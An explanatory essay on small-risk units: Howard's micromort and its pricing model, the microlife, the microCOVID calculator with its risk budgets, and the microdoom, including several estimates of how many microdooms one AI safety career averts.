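# Micromorts and microdooms as units for measuring AI catastrophe risk

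## What is a micromort, and how did Howard put a price on one?

A micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death for one person. The unit makes small probabilities easy to compare. A general anaesthetic kills about one patient in 100,000, according to the mathematics magazine Plus, so it carries 10 micromorts. Running a marathon carries about seven, according to Scientific American's *The Creepy Calculus of Measuring Death Risk*. Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University, introduced the unit around 1980 and showed how a person could put a price on it. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence later modelled the microdoom on it. A microdoom is one millionth of absolute probability of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential.

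Howard (1934–2024) joined the Stanford faculty in 1965 and spent his career on methods for making hard choices under uncertainty, according to Stanford Engineering's *Ronald Howard, a seminal figure in the field of decision analysis*. He named the field decision analysis. According to his colleague Matheson in *Engineering good decisions*, the name grew out of a seminar at General Electric, where a participant asked whether Howard's theory could help with a real decision about nuclear waste. A decision analyst writes down the options, the probability of each outcome, how much the decision-maker values each outcome and their attitude to risk, then works out which option fits. Howard held that a probability expresses what someone knows, not a fact about frequencies. A count of micromorts is therefore someone's judgement, even when it starts from accident statistics.

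### When the unit appeared

Plus magazine dates the micromort to the 1970s and Scientific American dates it to 1980, while other sources give 1979. The publication history explains most of the disagreement. In May 1978 Howard, Daniel Owen and James Matheson presented a paper on nuclear reactor design that included the price (about $2.4 million per unit of death risk) and the advice to use it only for risks below about one in a thousand, but not the word "micromort". *On Making Life and Death Decisions*, Howard's paper for a General Motors symposium on 8 and 9 October 1979, contains the word and its definition. Schwing and Albers published the symposium's proceedings as *Societal Risk Assessment* in 1980, and the paper was still in press that January, according to a contract report, Howard (1980), in *The Theory and Application of Decision Analysis*. Both papers are easiest to find in a later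 collection, Howard and Matheson (1984), in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*.

A second 1979 publication, Wilson (1979), *Analyzing the daily risks of life*, has probably added to the confusion. It printed a table of activities that each carry a one-in-a-million risk of death. The version that the University of Delaware reproduces in *Risks That Increase Probability of Death by One in a Million* includes smoking 1.4 cigarettes, drinking half a litre of wine and eating 100 charcoal-broiled steaks. This list sometimes circulates under Howard's name, but the table in his own paper is quite different and covers only accidents.

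### The black pill

Howard began with an offer. Someone hands you a black pill that will kill you, instantly and painlessly, with probability p, and promises x dollars if you swallow it. What is the smallest x you would accept? Dividing the payment by the risk gives

v(p) = x / p,

the value you are in effect placing on your life when you face a risk of that size. A person who wants $1,000 to run a 1-in-10,000 risk is acting as though his life were worth $10 million. As p shrinks towards zero, v(p) settles down to a constant. Howard called this constant the small-risk life value, and one millionth of it is the person's price for a micromort.

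Anyone could just announce such a price. Howard wanted to derive it from preferences that people find easier to state. His model reduces a life to two quantities: c, the yearly consumption a person enjoys beyond bare survival, and l, the years he has left. It combines them into a single measure of worth,

w = c × (l / L)^η,

where L is the person's expected remaining years and η is roughly the percentage of extra consumption that would make up for a life 1% shorter. A second formula captures attitude to risk:

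u = −e^(−w/ρ),

where ρ, the risk tolerance, is higher for people who are readier to gamble. The payment x buys an annuity, which adds ζx to consumption in every remaining year. Money left to heirs counts for nothing. The pill is then exactly as good as refusing it when

p × u(dead) + (1 − p) × E[u with c + ζx] = E[u with c],

with E standing for an average over the uncertain length of the person's life.

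Howard's "base case" is a 25-year-old man who consumes $20,000 a year and expects to live another 46.2 years. Howard sets η at 2, the interest rate at 5%, and the man's risk tolerance at $6,000. That risk tolerance means the man is roughly indifferent between his present prospects and a coin toss between $17,000 and $26,000 a year for life. His small-risk life value comes to $2.43 million, or $2.43 per micromort, so he would take a pill with a 1-in-10,000 chance of death if paid more than $243.

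Above p = 0.103, no payment would persuade him to accept the risk, so he would turn down Russian roulette (p = 1/6) at any price. Under the formula for u, death scores −1, his present prospects score −0.103, and unlimited wealth can only bring the score up towards 0. A gamble with more than a 10.3% chance of death is therefore worse than his present prospects, even if surviving it made him infinitely rich. Howard wanted the model to produce this refusal. He wrote in 1984 that it was the simplest model he had analysed that had both a cutoff of this kind and a small-risk life value. With a utility function that gives death a finite score but rises without limit, such as the square root of w, the man would have a price for any risk short of certain death. The 0.103 cutoff therefore deserves much less weight than the general point that the price per unit of risk climbs as the risk grows.

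The $2.43 price also depends on its inputs. Halving consumption and risk tolerance together halves it to about $1.22. An interest rate of 10% gives $1.42, and 2.5% gives $3.62. The price falls with age, from $2.67 at 15 to $2.16 at 35. The trade-off between consumption and length of life, which seems the hardest input to state, barely affects it.

### The white pill and the 1,000-micromort limit

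People more often pay to avoid a risk than accept money to take one. To model this case, Howard supposed that a person already faces a hazard, such as an operation, that will kill him with probability p, and asked how much that person would pay for a white pill that removes the danger. The same equations apply, except that consumption falls by ζx instead of rising, and the person cannot pay more than he has. The base-case man's total wealth is $363,000, the price of an annuity of $20,000 a year, so that is the most he could pay to escape certain death.

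| Risk of death | Least he would accept to run it | Most he would pay to remove it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 micromort | $2.43 | $2.43 |
| 100 micromorts (1 in 10,000) | $243 | $243 |
| 1,000 micromorts (1 in 1,000) | about $2,430 | about $2,430 |
| 1 in 6 | no sum is enough | less than $363,000 |
| Certain death | no sum is enough | $363,000 |

The buying and selling prices agree for small risks because the sums involved hardly change the man's circumstances. Spread over his life as an annuity, $2,430 comes to about $134 a year, and he consumes $20,000 a year. At that scale, a dollar gained and a dollar lost matter about equally to him, so he buys and sells risk at the same rate. With larger sums, each extra dollar he receives is worth less to him, and each extra dollar he gives up is one he needs more. As the risk grows, the selling price therefore rises to infinity, while the buying price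 stops at $363,000.

Howard thought this removed a long-standing objection to any finite value of life, that hardly anyone would sell his life for a finite sum. In his model, a man can refuse every offer for his life and still be limited in what he can spend to save it. The $2.43 million is a rate for trading money against the risk of death, and it applies only when the risk is small. It is nearly seven times what the man could ever pay, and he would not accept it in exchange for being killed.

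Howard introduced the micromort partly for convenience and partly to stress that the price applies only when the risk is small. He put the limit at "say, 1000 micromorts", a round number that leaves some margin, since in the base case the payment stays roughly proportional to the risk until about 10,000. For bigger risks, which he thought most people meet mainly in medicine, he recommended going back to the full model. In 1984 he gave the name "incremental fallacy" to the mistake the unit is meant to prevent, which is to infer from a person's willingness to take some extra risk for money a sum that he ought to accept for being killed. He added that the price of a given extra risk should rise with the total risk a person faces. He admitted that quoting the price per micromort was only a cosmetic change, but he thought it was worthwhile.

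### Accidents and continuing hazards

Howard then applied this price to American accident statistics for 1966. Motor vehicles killed 53,041 people that year, or 270 micromorts for each member of the population. At $2.43 per micromort, the base-case man would pay $656 a year to eliminate that risk. Falls accounted for 100 micromorts, worth $243 to him; fires and explosions for 40, worth $97; and aircraft for 7.5, worth $18. Eliminating every kind of accident would be worth $1,384 a year to him. Howard concluded that the value of safety has a limit. For this man, a device that eliminated road deaths would be a bad purchase at $1,000 a year.

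These are population averages. E. V. Anderson, a member of the symposium audience, pointed out that about 90% of the people who die in falls are 65 or older, so a young man should not use the figure of 100. Howard agreed that each person should use the probability he believes describes his own case, but cautioned that everybody thinks he drives better than everybody else.

Unlike a pill, many dangers last for years, so Howard worked with the chance of dying in each year of life for someone alive when the year begins. An extra 250 micromorts in every remaining year, about the risk from cars, would cut the base-case man's life expectancy by 0.3 years. He would want $13,000 at once, or $700 a year, to accept it. Doubling his chance of death in every year, which some people considered equivalent to heavy smoking, would cut his life expectancy by 7.8 years, and he would want $212,000 at once,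 or $12,400 a year.

F. E. Burke of the University of Waterloo could not derive one pair of figures from the other, because the loss of life expectancy is 26 times as large in the second case but the lump sum is only about 16 times as large. Howard replied that payment is not proportional to lost life expectancy, since an added hazard changes the whole distribution of possible lifespans and does not just remove years from the end. This distinguishes his approach from the later microlife, which counts expected time lost in half-hours.

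### Who may set the price

Most of the second half of the 1980 paper is about ethics, which Howard considered necessary. He started from the principle that people have a right to their own bodies, and concluded that nobody may impose a large risk on someone else without consent. Only the person at risk, or an agent they appoint, may set the price. A court would need evidence of that price from how the person lives. For example, a circus performer who takes large risks for pay could hardly claim that no sum would compensate him for a much smaller risk.

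Everyone endangers everyone else a little, so Howard needed a way to tell which imposed risks matter. He multiplied the probability of death by the victim's own small-risk life value and called the product the risk evaluation, whose size would determine the remedy.

- Below about 10 cents, or one hundred-thousandth of average annual income, the risk is trifling and the law ignores it.
- Above about $10, or one thousandth of average income, the risk is serious. The victim can get an injunction, and whoever wants to go on must buy his consent at whatever price he names or make the activity safer.
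- In the medium range between them, the activity may continue if the person creating the risk buys insurance that would pay the victim's estate his full small-risk life value.

These thresholds are strict. At $2.43 per micromort, a risk stops being trifling at about 0.04 micromorts and becomes serious at about four. A plant that exposed its neighbours to 100 micromorts a year would be far above the serious threshold, and not even the government could force them to accept it. Howard proposed a market in options to deal with neighbours who refuse to sell. A developer might pay each resident $10 now for the right to impose 100 micromorts a year on them later, at $100 a year, do the same in several towns, and build wherever enough people agreed. The base-case man would refuse, because his price for 100 micromorts is $243. For risks below one in a thousand, Howard would have courts treat the sale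 of a right to impose risk like any sale of property. Above that limit, the seller could always change his mind, though he would owe any damages he had promised in the contract.

At the symposium, M. E. Paté of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked Howard how he would combine the individual figures of people with different ages, incomes and risks to judge a public policy. "That's precisely what I would not do," Howard answered. He would supply a common figure for three or four people buying an aeroplane together, because they had agreed to the procedure. He thought it was dangerous to let people price the lives of others, because they could make the value as small as they liked. Exercises with his students had produced small-risk life values from $1 million to $50 million. He knew that others wanted to survey the population with his model and wished them luck, but said, "I just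 hope that it won't be used for public policy decisions."

Howard's sensitivity figures give another reason for caution. If a man who consumes half as much puts half the price on a micromort, a planner who used each person's own price would spend less on protecting the poor.

J. H. Wiggins, a risk consultant in the room, objected that all of society imposes serious risks on others all the time. Howard conceded that many people do, but said he would not intentionally do so or encourage it. A. S. Curran, a county health commissioner, said that officials sometimes have to take responsibility for such trade-offs, such as when they ask taxpayers to pay to keep a solvent out of well water. Howard replied that he did not want health commissions deciding about his life. He preferred that manufacturers stamp each product with the life value used in its design and let customers choose. He agreed, when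 asked, that the number should go on highways too.

The scheme is probably weakest for highways. A buyer can turn down a car, but a road has one design for thousands of drivers whose prices may differ fiftyfold, so someone has to pick a figure for all of them. The 1978 reactor paper in Howard and Matheson argues for using one figure across projects. It reports that analysts valued a life at $140,000 in highway planning, while proposed rules for radioactive waste implied $5 million. Moving money from waste control to highways would save lives at no extra cost. The arithmetic is hard to fault, but the argument does compare lives across people. Howard could accept it from a designer acting for customers who had agreed, but not from the state.

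### Disability and the microprobability

Howard's *On fates comparable to death* (1984) extended the model to lasting disability by also asking what fraction f of your remaining years, lived in the health you expect, would be just as good as all of them lived with the disability. Someone who considers 30% of their remaining years with sight just as good as all of them blind has f = 0.3. The rest of the calculation is the same. For the base-case man, a one-in-a-million chance of a disability at f = 0.3 costs $1.70, compared with $2.43 for a micromort. At f = 0.9, which might describe the loss of a finger, it costs about 9 cents.

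Small risks of different kinds can then be added up. Howard imagined an activity with a 50-in-a-million chance of death, a 250-in-a-million chance of a disability at f = 0.3 and a 700-in-a-million chance of one at f = 0.9. The man would want $121.50, $424 and $60.90 for these risks, or about $606 in total, most of it for the disability risks. For large risks, simple addition fails again, and the risk a person will accept depends heavily on how good his life is without the gamble. A man already disabled at f = 0.5 would accept up to a 38% chance of death in a free operation that would otherwise cure him, far above the 10.3% at which the healthy man refuses any amount of money.

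In that paper Howard also measured risks in "microprobability" units, and five years later, in *Microrisks for Medical Decision Analysis* (Howard, 1989), he made the term the basis of the whole scheme. He defined a microprobability as a one-in-a-million probability of any event, and a micromort as a one-in-a-million probability of death. His audience was doctors and patients, and he used the example of a woman deciding whether to have an arteriogram, an X-ray of the blood vessels, for a suspected malformation in her head. General-purpose curves by sex, age and economic situation would let a patient find an approximate price for a micromort without working through the model. To give a sense of scale, he wrote that Americans faced about 270 micromorts a year from motor vehicles, the same figure he had worked out from 1966 deaths.

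## How do the microlife and the microCOVID differ from the micromort?

A micromort measures the chance that a single exposure kills someone soon. It suits an anaesthetic or a parachute jump, but is awkward for smoking, which may kill decades later, and for a virus that most people survive and can pass on. David Spiegelhalter, a statistician at the University of Cambridge, proposed the microlife, half an hour of life expectancy, for habits and exposures that act over years. The microCOVID is a one-in-a-million chance of catching COVID-19. Members and friends of a communal house in San Francisco created it in 2020 to help them decide what they could safely do.

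### Half an hour of life expectancy

A British man of 22 could expect to live to about 79, as Spiegelhalter noted in *Understanding uncertainty* (2012). That left him 57 years, or about a million half-hours. A microlife, which is half an hour, is therefore about a millionth of a young adult's remaining life.

Later that year, *Using speed of ageing and “microlives”* (Spiegelhalter, 2012) made the full case in the BMJ, a medical journal. The public mostly hears about slow risks through hazard ratios, which divide the yearly death risk of people with some habit by that of similar people without it. One study had found a ratio of 1.13 for an extra 85-gram portion of red meat a day, and the Daily Express reported that eating less meat could prevent 10% of all deaths. Life tables convert the same ratio into a loss of about one year of life expectancy, so a man of 35 who eats the extra portion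 every day can expect to die at 79 instead of 80. Over 45 years, that is about a week per year, or half an hour per day, so each portion shortens his life by one microlife on average.

The conversion works for other hazard ratios because adult death rates climb with age in a regular way. To a good approximation,

h(t) = B × e^(kt),

where h(t) is the yearly risk of death at age t, B is a constant and k is about 0.09, so the risk doubles roughly every 7.7 years. Multiplying h(t) by a constant hazard ratio r gives the risk of someone ln(r)/k years older. A person under 40 with the habit loses about that many years of life expectancy, or roughly 11 × ln(r). A ratio of 2 costs 7.6 years, close to the 7.8 years that Howard calculated for a man whose risk of death doubles in every year.

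Spiegelhalter divided the loss in life expectancy by the days remaining to get a daily figure. A year lost over 48 years is exactly half an hour a day, because a day has 48 half-hours. For a hazard ratio r between 0.75 and 1.3, he found that a 35-year-old man loses about 10.9 × ln(r) microlives a day and a woman about 9.3 × ln(r), so each extra 10% of yearly risk means losing about one microlife a day. For red meat, the formula gives 1.3 for a man, which Spiegelhalter rounded to 1.

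| Daily habit, for a man of 35 | Hazard ratio | Change in life expectancy (years) | Microlives per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smoking 15–24 cigarettes | 2.17 | −7.7 | −10 |
| Being 5 kg overweight | 1.09 | −0.8 | −1 |
| Two hours of television | 1.08 | −0.7 | −1 |
| First alcoholic drink | 0.90 | +1.1 | +1 |
| Each further drink, up to six | 1.06 | −0.7 | −½ |
| First 20 minutes of moderate exercise | 0.81 | +2.2 | +2 |
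| Five or more servings of fruit and vegetables | 0.66 | +4.3 | +4 |

A man who smokes 20 cigarettes a day loses five hours of life expectancy daily, as if he were ageing 29 hours every 24 hours. Spiegelhalter thought this comparison would affect people who don't worry about losing a year or two at the end of life. He developed the idea in *How old are you, really?* (Spiegelhalter, 2016), which restates hazard ratios as the "effective age" of a person's body.

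Microlife figures are rough. In January 2012 Spiegelhalter estimated that a man loses a microlife for every seven British units of alcohol, about two pints of strong beer. By December his table implied a microlife for every two drinks after the first, or about two and a half units. The two estimates came from different studies. Microlife estimates also compare people who have a habit with people who don't, so some of the difference in life expectancy may come from other differences between the groups. They average over a lifetime of the habit, so nobody can say what two cigarettes do to someone who never smokes again.

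### Counting deaths and counting lost life

A rider who gets home safely starts the next day with no micromorts from the trip, whereas a smoker's microlives accumulate. Spiegelhalter and Pearson (2010), in an earlier *Understanding uncertainty* article, compared a micromort to one ticket in a lottery with a million tickets, where the winner dies. Someone who survives an acute risk can throw the ticket away, but a smoker keeps every ticket and faces a new draw each day. Future acute risks still add up, so somebody planning 100 parachute jumps at 10 micromorts each faces about 1,000 micromorts at the outset.

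A death also counts the same in micromorts however much life the person had left. Suppose a 20-year-old can expect another 60 years and an 80-year-old another eight, and each has a general anaesthetic carrying 10 micromorts. On average, each loses 10 millionths of their remaining life, which is about five and a quarter hours (10.5 microlives) for the 20-year-old and 42 minutes (1.4 microlives) for the 80-year-old.

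British government bodies have used both ways of counting. The Department for Transport valued a statistical life at £1.6 million, which implies £1.60 per micromort. The value of a statistical life is the rate at which governments trade money against small changes in the risk of death, based on what people pay or accept for such changes. NICE, which advises the National Health Service on treatments, suggested paying up to £30,000 for a year of healthy life, or about £1.70 per microlife. Spiegelhalter noted that these prices are similar, though the two methods give similar values only for the young. If all the remaining years are healthy, removing one micromort is worth £1.80 for the 20-year-old and 24p for the 80-year-old at NICE's rate, while the transport figure is £1.60 for both. Choosing a unit therefore means making a value judgment about whether an old person's death counts for less.

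### The cost of a lunch in microCOVIDs

Like the micromort, the microCOVID is a one-in-a-million chance, but of catching COVID rather than of dying. catherio (2020), in *microCOVID.org*, announced a web calculator for the unit on 29 August 2020 on LessWrong, an online forum where writers also took up the microdoom. Catherine Olsson and six others wrote the white paper behind the calculator, and warned in the microCOVID Project's *Introduction* that they were not experts and that the work had not been peer reviewed.

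The microCOVID Project's *Computing microCOVIDs* gives the formula:

cost in microCOVIDs = Activity Risk × Person Risk.

Person Risk is the chance, in millionths, that the other person currently has COVID. Activity Risk is the chance that the activity passes the virus on if they do. The microCOVID Project's *Activity Risk* starts from a 14% chance of transmission during an hour of unmasked conversation indoors at three feet. The project first used 6% and raised it by half twice as more contagious variants spread. Being outdoors divides the 14% by 20, sitting six feet apart divides it by 2, and a surgical mask on the other person divides it by 4, while shouting multiplies it by 5.

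A two-hour lunch in the park with a friend sitting six feet away has an Activity Risk of 14% × 2 / 20 / 2 = 0.7%. If the friend has a 1% chance of carrying the virus, the Person Risk is 10,000 and the total risk is 70 microCOVIDs. The same lunch indoors at three feet has an Activity Risk of 28% and a total risk of 2,800 microCOVIDs.

People can add up the microCOVIDs from their activities over a week or a year as long as the total stays small. The exact method is to multiply the chances of staying uninfected, so a million microCOVIDs from independent activities would mean a 63% chance of infection rather than 100%. At 100,000 microCOVIDs, adding overstates the risk by about 5%, and above a 10% risk of infection the calculator multiplies the chances instead.

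### Risk budgets

Howard put a price on a micromort but set no yearly limit, whereas the microCOVID's creators set a yearly limit and let people take risks within it. The nine members of their house agreed to keep each person's chance of infection below 1% a year, or 10,000 microCOVIDs, according to the microCOVID Project's *We measure the riskiness of interactions in “microCOVIDs”*. That is 192 a week, which the calculator rounds to 200. For someone living alone, the lunch in the park would use about a third of a week's allowance, and the indoor lunch would use more than 14 weeks' allowance.

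The microCOVID Project's *Q&A* justifies the 1% budget by comparison with driving. About 12% of infected people still had symptoms after 18 weeks, so a 1% chance of infection meant roughly a 0.12% chance of lasting illness. A year of average American driving carried a similar chance of lasting injury. The comparison is loose because the driving figure counts impairment five years after a crash, not 18 weeks. This probably makes COVID look worse than it should and the budget stricter than it should be.

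The risk of death from a given infection budget also varies from person to person. By the project's figures, COVID killed 0.1–0.2% of infected people under 40 and 2–3% of those over 60, so the 10,000 microCOVIDs come to 10–20 micromorts a year for the younger group and 200–300 for the older. The project suggested a budget of 1,000 microCOVIDs for vulnerable people, which lowers the older group's risk to 20–30 micromorts.

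Housemates also infect each other, so the microCOVID Project's *Using the Risk Tracker with your household/pod* divides the budget. If each person has a 30% chance of catching the virus from an infected housemate, each of N housemates may take on

R / (1 + 0.3 × (N − 1))

microCOVIDs from outside, where R is the most that any one of them will accept. In a house of seven with R at 192 a week, each person gets 68. Their own activities then account for 68 of their risk, and 30% of what the other six bring home makes up nearly all the rest.

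One household of seven people used to hold meetings to approve anything riskier than seeing someone outdoors, masked and distanced. Members had to weigh one person's visit to a bodyworker against another's visit to a partner. After they adopted the 68-point allowance, each could decide alone, and stress over COVID fell "dramatically", according to the microCOVID Project's *microCOVID Risk Tracker*. The account is a testimonial from a housemate who helped build the tracker, but it shows what the budget was for.

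Others questioned the idea of a budget. In *Mildly against COVID risk budgets*, optimizationprocess imagined someone who could catch COVID but never transmit it, and saw no reason why that person's earlier visit to a coffee shop should affect whether they attend a party. The past risk is the same either way, so only the party's own risk and value matter. This seems right for someone deciding alone, who could do better with a price per microCOVID, as Howard did with micromorts. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Risk Budgets vs. Basic Decision Theory* replied that budgets matter most for coordination, since housemates can agree on an allowance more easily than on a complicated set of rules.

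### Errors and decline

The microCOVID Project thought its estimates were probably right within a factor of three and almost certainly within a factor of ten. Its *Uncertainty Estimation* gave each main input a range and simulated the combined effect, using figures from before the Delta variant. For an hour of unmasked conversation indoors, the calculator gave 236 microCOVIDs and the simulation gave a 90% range of 67 to 640. For the same conversation outdoors, the figures were 12 and 1.5 to 36. Errors of this size could turn a yearly risk budget of 1% into an actual risk of 3%, but they would rarely reverse the choice between lunch in the park and lunch indoors.

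F. Perry Wilson, an epidemiologist at Yale, worried that the calculator could give people "a false sense of security", as Mental Floss reported. In *Microcovid Becoming Less Useful*, the blogger jefftk (2022) complained instead that it was making people too cautious. Its data had stopped updating on 7 February, and it projected rising case numbers forward but not falling ones. It gave a random person in his county a 0.78% chance of having COVID. With current data and a downward projection, he got 0.043%, about 18 times lower and well outside the project's factor-of-ten margin of error. He also thought the default budget was far too small for vaccinated people. He suggested that they use no budget most of the time and about 10,000 microCOVIDs a week when hospitals were under strain. He estimated that this weekly budget carried about a 50% risk of catching COVID over a year, although compounding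 the weekly risk gives 41%.

At its height the calculator drew about 1,400 visitors a day, and twice that around Thanksgiving, a contributor said in IEEE Spectrum's *These Technologists Are Trying to Make COVID-19 Risk Assessment More of a Science*. Volunteers ran the project, and as the pandemic faded it entered what a LessWrong post, *What would you like from Microcovid.org?*, called "something of a limbo". The formula still works, but by August 2025 the microCOVID Project was asking visitors to enter their own estimate of the local infection level, one of its two inputs, because the United States no longer had consistent reporting.

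### Do people understand these units better?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether people understand a risk better in micromorts, microlives or microCOVIDs than as "1 in X". Spiegelhalter acknowledged in the BMJ that further studies would be needed to measure any effect of microlives on behaviour. He cited a randomised trial in which smokers who were told their "lung age" were more likely to quit. The trial suggests that describing a risk as faster ageing can change behaviour, but it did not test microlives themselves.

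Keage and Loetscher (2018), in *Estimating everyday risk*, compared people's intuitions about risk with micromort values. They asked 284 online participants to place 20 activities on a line running from very low to very high risk of death. The activities ranged from walking 27 miles, at one micromort, to climbing Everest, at 12,000. Participants tended to rate the more dangerous activities as riskier, but judged the relative differences poorly. Accuracy was hard because the line was 800 pixels long and, with Everest at the far end, every other activity would belong in the first 68 pixels. The result suggests that people need help judging the size of small risks, but it cannot show that micromorts provide that help, because the participants were not using them.

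Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2021) provide the nearest evidence on formats in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*. They surveyed 5,520 people in Britain in June and July 2020 and also conducted interviews. They recommended giving a person's risk of dying mainly as a percentage, together with a number out of 10,000, because the second format made the same risk seem higher, though the differences were generally small. People found it less helpful to see the likelihood of other risks they faced. That counts somewhat against micromorts, since much of their appeal lies in comparing the risks of different activities, such as having an anaesthetic and running a marathon.

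### Event, exposure and budget

Three features of these units carry over to other risks: a named event, a stated exposure and a budget. The event must be definite enough for people to agree whether it has happened. The microCOVID measures the risk of any infection, with or without symptoms, so anyone who cares mainly about death or long illness has to make a further conversion.

A count of micromorts also means little without a stated exposure, as Spiegelhalter and Pearson pointed out. They measured the risk of transport by distance, of anaesthetics by the operation and of hospital stays by the night. A night in an English hospital carried at least 75 micromorts from lapses in safety alone. Accidents, murders and suicides added up to about one micromort a day for the average person in England and Wales, or more than 300 a year.

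A budget sets how much risk people will accept over a period and who may use it. The seven housemates could set one because they all faced the same danger, could see how much each person added to it, and had agreed on the total.

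## What is a microdoom, and how many does one AI safety career avert?

A microdoom is a one-in-a-million absolute probability of existential catastrophe. The term appeared in a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good with their careers and money. The post estimated how much one more person working on AI safety, meaning research and policy work to prevent such a catastrophe, reduces the risk. Two simple models gave reductions of 49 and 10 microdooms for an additional career, and a third gave an average of 286 for people already in the field.

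Microdooms measure absolute reductions in risk. Cutting the risk from 20% to 10% averts 100,000 microdooms, and so does cutting it from 70% to 60%, even though the first cut halves the risk and the second reduces it by only a seventh.

### Converting microdooms to micromorts

If the catastrophe kills everyone, one microdoom is one micromort for each living person. With about 8 billion people alive, that comes to 8,000 expected deaths.

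The conversion fails for existential catastrophes that most people survive, such as AI systems taking power permanently. For someone who thinks that 40% of the probability of doom lies in such outcomes, one microdoom equals 0.6 micromorts per person. Conversely, an AI disaster that killed a billion people, but from which humanity recovered, would add micromorts but no microdooms. Timing also matters, because a catastrophe in 2090 poses little danger to someone who is 60 today.

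### The three models of 2023

The author called the models "extremely naive and simple" and noted that they assume an existential risk from AI above 20%. The models start from a workforce of 350 people.

In the first model, a workforce of 100,000 would cut the risk by 20 percentage points, and the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of people. The post's text gives the result without the formula, but the natural one is

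R(n) = 0.20 × ln(n) / ln(100,000),

where R(n) is the reduction that n people achieve. Adding one person to 350 then averts

0.20 × ln(351/350) / ln(100,000) ≈ 0.0000496,

or just under 50 microdooms. The post has 49, so its formula is probably this one or a close variant.

Under this formula, every doubling of the field averts about 12,000 microdooms, or 1.2 percentage points of risk. The 350 people already in the field would have removed about 10 of the 20 points. The formula also implies that going from one person to two would help as much as going from 50,000 to 100,000. That is hard to believe, but a career decision depends only on how much one more person helps near the field's present size.

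That size has changed. *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) cites a September 2025 count of about 1,100 full-time workers, roughly 600 of them technical, which lowers the formula's result from 49 microdooms to 16. The count covers people at AI safety organisations, so it misses academics and others who do similar work without the label. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026), an article for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates that "only a few thousand people" focus on the most important challenges from AI. With 3,000 people, the formula gives about 6 microdooms.

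Nobody knows the ideal size of the field, but it has little effect. Raising it from 100,000 to 10 million people lowers the original answer only from 50 microdooms to 35. The assumed reduction in risk matters much more, because the answer is proportional to it. According to Hazem, the median estimate of the risk in a survey of 2,778 AI researchers was 5%. Someone who accepts that estimate cannot assume a 20-point reduction, since the risk can fall by at most 5 points. Even if 100,000 people would eliminate the risk completely, the formula gives about 12 microdooms for a newcomer to a field of 350, and 4 in a field of 1,100.

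The second model is linear, so if growth from 350 to 10,000 people removes 10 percentage points of risk, each newcomer averts 0.10/9,650, or about 10 microdooms. Under the logarithmic formula, the same growth removes only 5.8 points, but the next person averts 50 microdooms and the 10,000th averts fewer than two.

The third model divides up what the field has already achieved. It assumes that the 350 people together reduce the risk by 10 percentage points, which makes the mean 0.10/350, or 286 microdooms each. It also assumes that impact follows a Pareto distribution, a skewed curve that often describes wealth, with a tenth of the people accounting for 90% of the total. The published figures are 14 microdooms at the 10th percentile, 31 at the median and 269 at the 90th, so most people fall far below the mean. An exact Pareto curve with a 90/10 split has a median of about 25 and a 90th percentile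 of about 118, so the published percentiles probably come from a random simulation or a somewhat different curve.

A newcomer with no idea where they will fall on the curve might reasonably expect the mean rather than the median, but 286 is the wrong number for them because it is an average share of past impact. Early workers may have taken the most valuable projects, and some of a newcomer's work would have happened anyway. The difference can be large. In the logarithmic model, the first 350 people also reduce risk by about 10 percentage points, or roughly 290 microdooms each, but the next person averts only 50.

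The author concluded that one additional professional averts at least one microdoom. This holds for the post's inputs, but not for some lower estimates of the risk. Hazem reports that superforecasters, people with strong records in predicting world events, put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. If a field of 100,000 could remove all of that risk, then under the logarithmic formula a newcomer to today's field of 1,100 would avert about 0.3 microdooms.

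### A deliberately sceptical estimate

Hazem, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, was choosing between AI safety and starting a business in order to donate the profits. The estimate, from April 2026, therefore expresses the value of a safety career as an equivalent donation to the charities that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, recommends for saving lives cheaply. Hazem tried to choose modest inputs:

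- The chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.75%.
- Each doubling of all the safety research done so far cuts that risk by 5% of its value.
- The career runs from graduation in May 2029 to the arrival of artificial general intelligence around 2033, after which the work no longer matters. Because new graduates produce less than experienced researchers, these 3.6 years count as 1.7 researcher-years, out of about 15,000 for the whole field.
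- Only 30% of the contribution is additional, because someone else might have done the job.
- About 90 billion people are at stake. With 3.3 billion births per generation and a 2% risk of extinction from other causes in each, the expected number of future people is about 165 billion. Hazem halves the loss because the catastrophe may not be permanent. Adding the 8 billion people now alive gives roughly 90 billion.
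- GiveWell's charities save a life for $4,000.

The result was $13.6 million for the whole career. Hazem did not convert this to microdooms, but a rough estimate is possible. At $4,000 per life, $13.6 million saves 3,400 lives. Dividing 3,400 by the 90 billion people at stake gives a risk reduction of about 0.04 in a million, or 0.04 microdooms. Multiplying the listed inputs directly gives about 0.02, so both figures are rough. Both also include catastrophes from which humanity would recover, and a strict count of microdooms, which excludes these, would be about half as large.

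On 18 May 2026 Hazem added a correction to the article, which had attributed the 0.75% risk to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record. A member had pointed out that the group's 2022 estimate was 25%. The article had also cited a January 2026 AGI forecast from the group that did not exist, and the real forecast was from January 2023. Hazem could not trace the 0.75%, but had used Claude, an AI model, to look for sources and had probably not checked the figure. The article is otherwise unchanged, and Hazem now endorses it only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. With a 25% risk and everything else the same, the back-calculated figure rises 33-fold, to about one microdoom.

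| Calculation | Microdooms per career |
| --- | --- |
| Logarithmic, 350 people in the field | 49 |
| Logarithmic, 1,100 people | 16 |
| Logarithmic, 3,000 people | 6 |
| Linear, 350 to 10,000 people | 10 |
| Pareto, share of past impact | mean 286, median 31 |
| Hazem, 0.75% risk (back-calculated) | about 0.04 |
| Hazem, 25% risk (back-calculated) | about 1 |

The corrected estimate is closer to the 2023 one than it appears in the table. Five per cent of a 25% risk is 1.25 percentage points, so doubling research averts 12,500 microdooms, almost exactly what the logarithmic model gives for doubling the workforce. The remaining gap comes from how much one career adds. In 2023 a newcomer enlarged the field by one part in 350, whereas Hazem's graduate adds about one part in 9,000 to the research total, and only 30% of that counts. A longer or more productive career would close much of the gap,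 even if views about AI risk stayed the same.

### Guessed inputs

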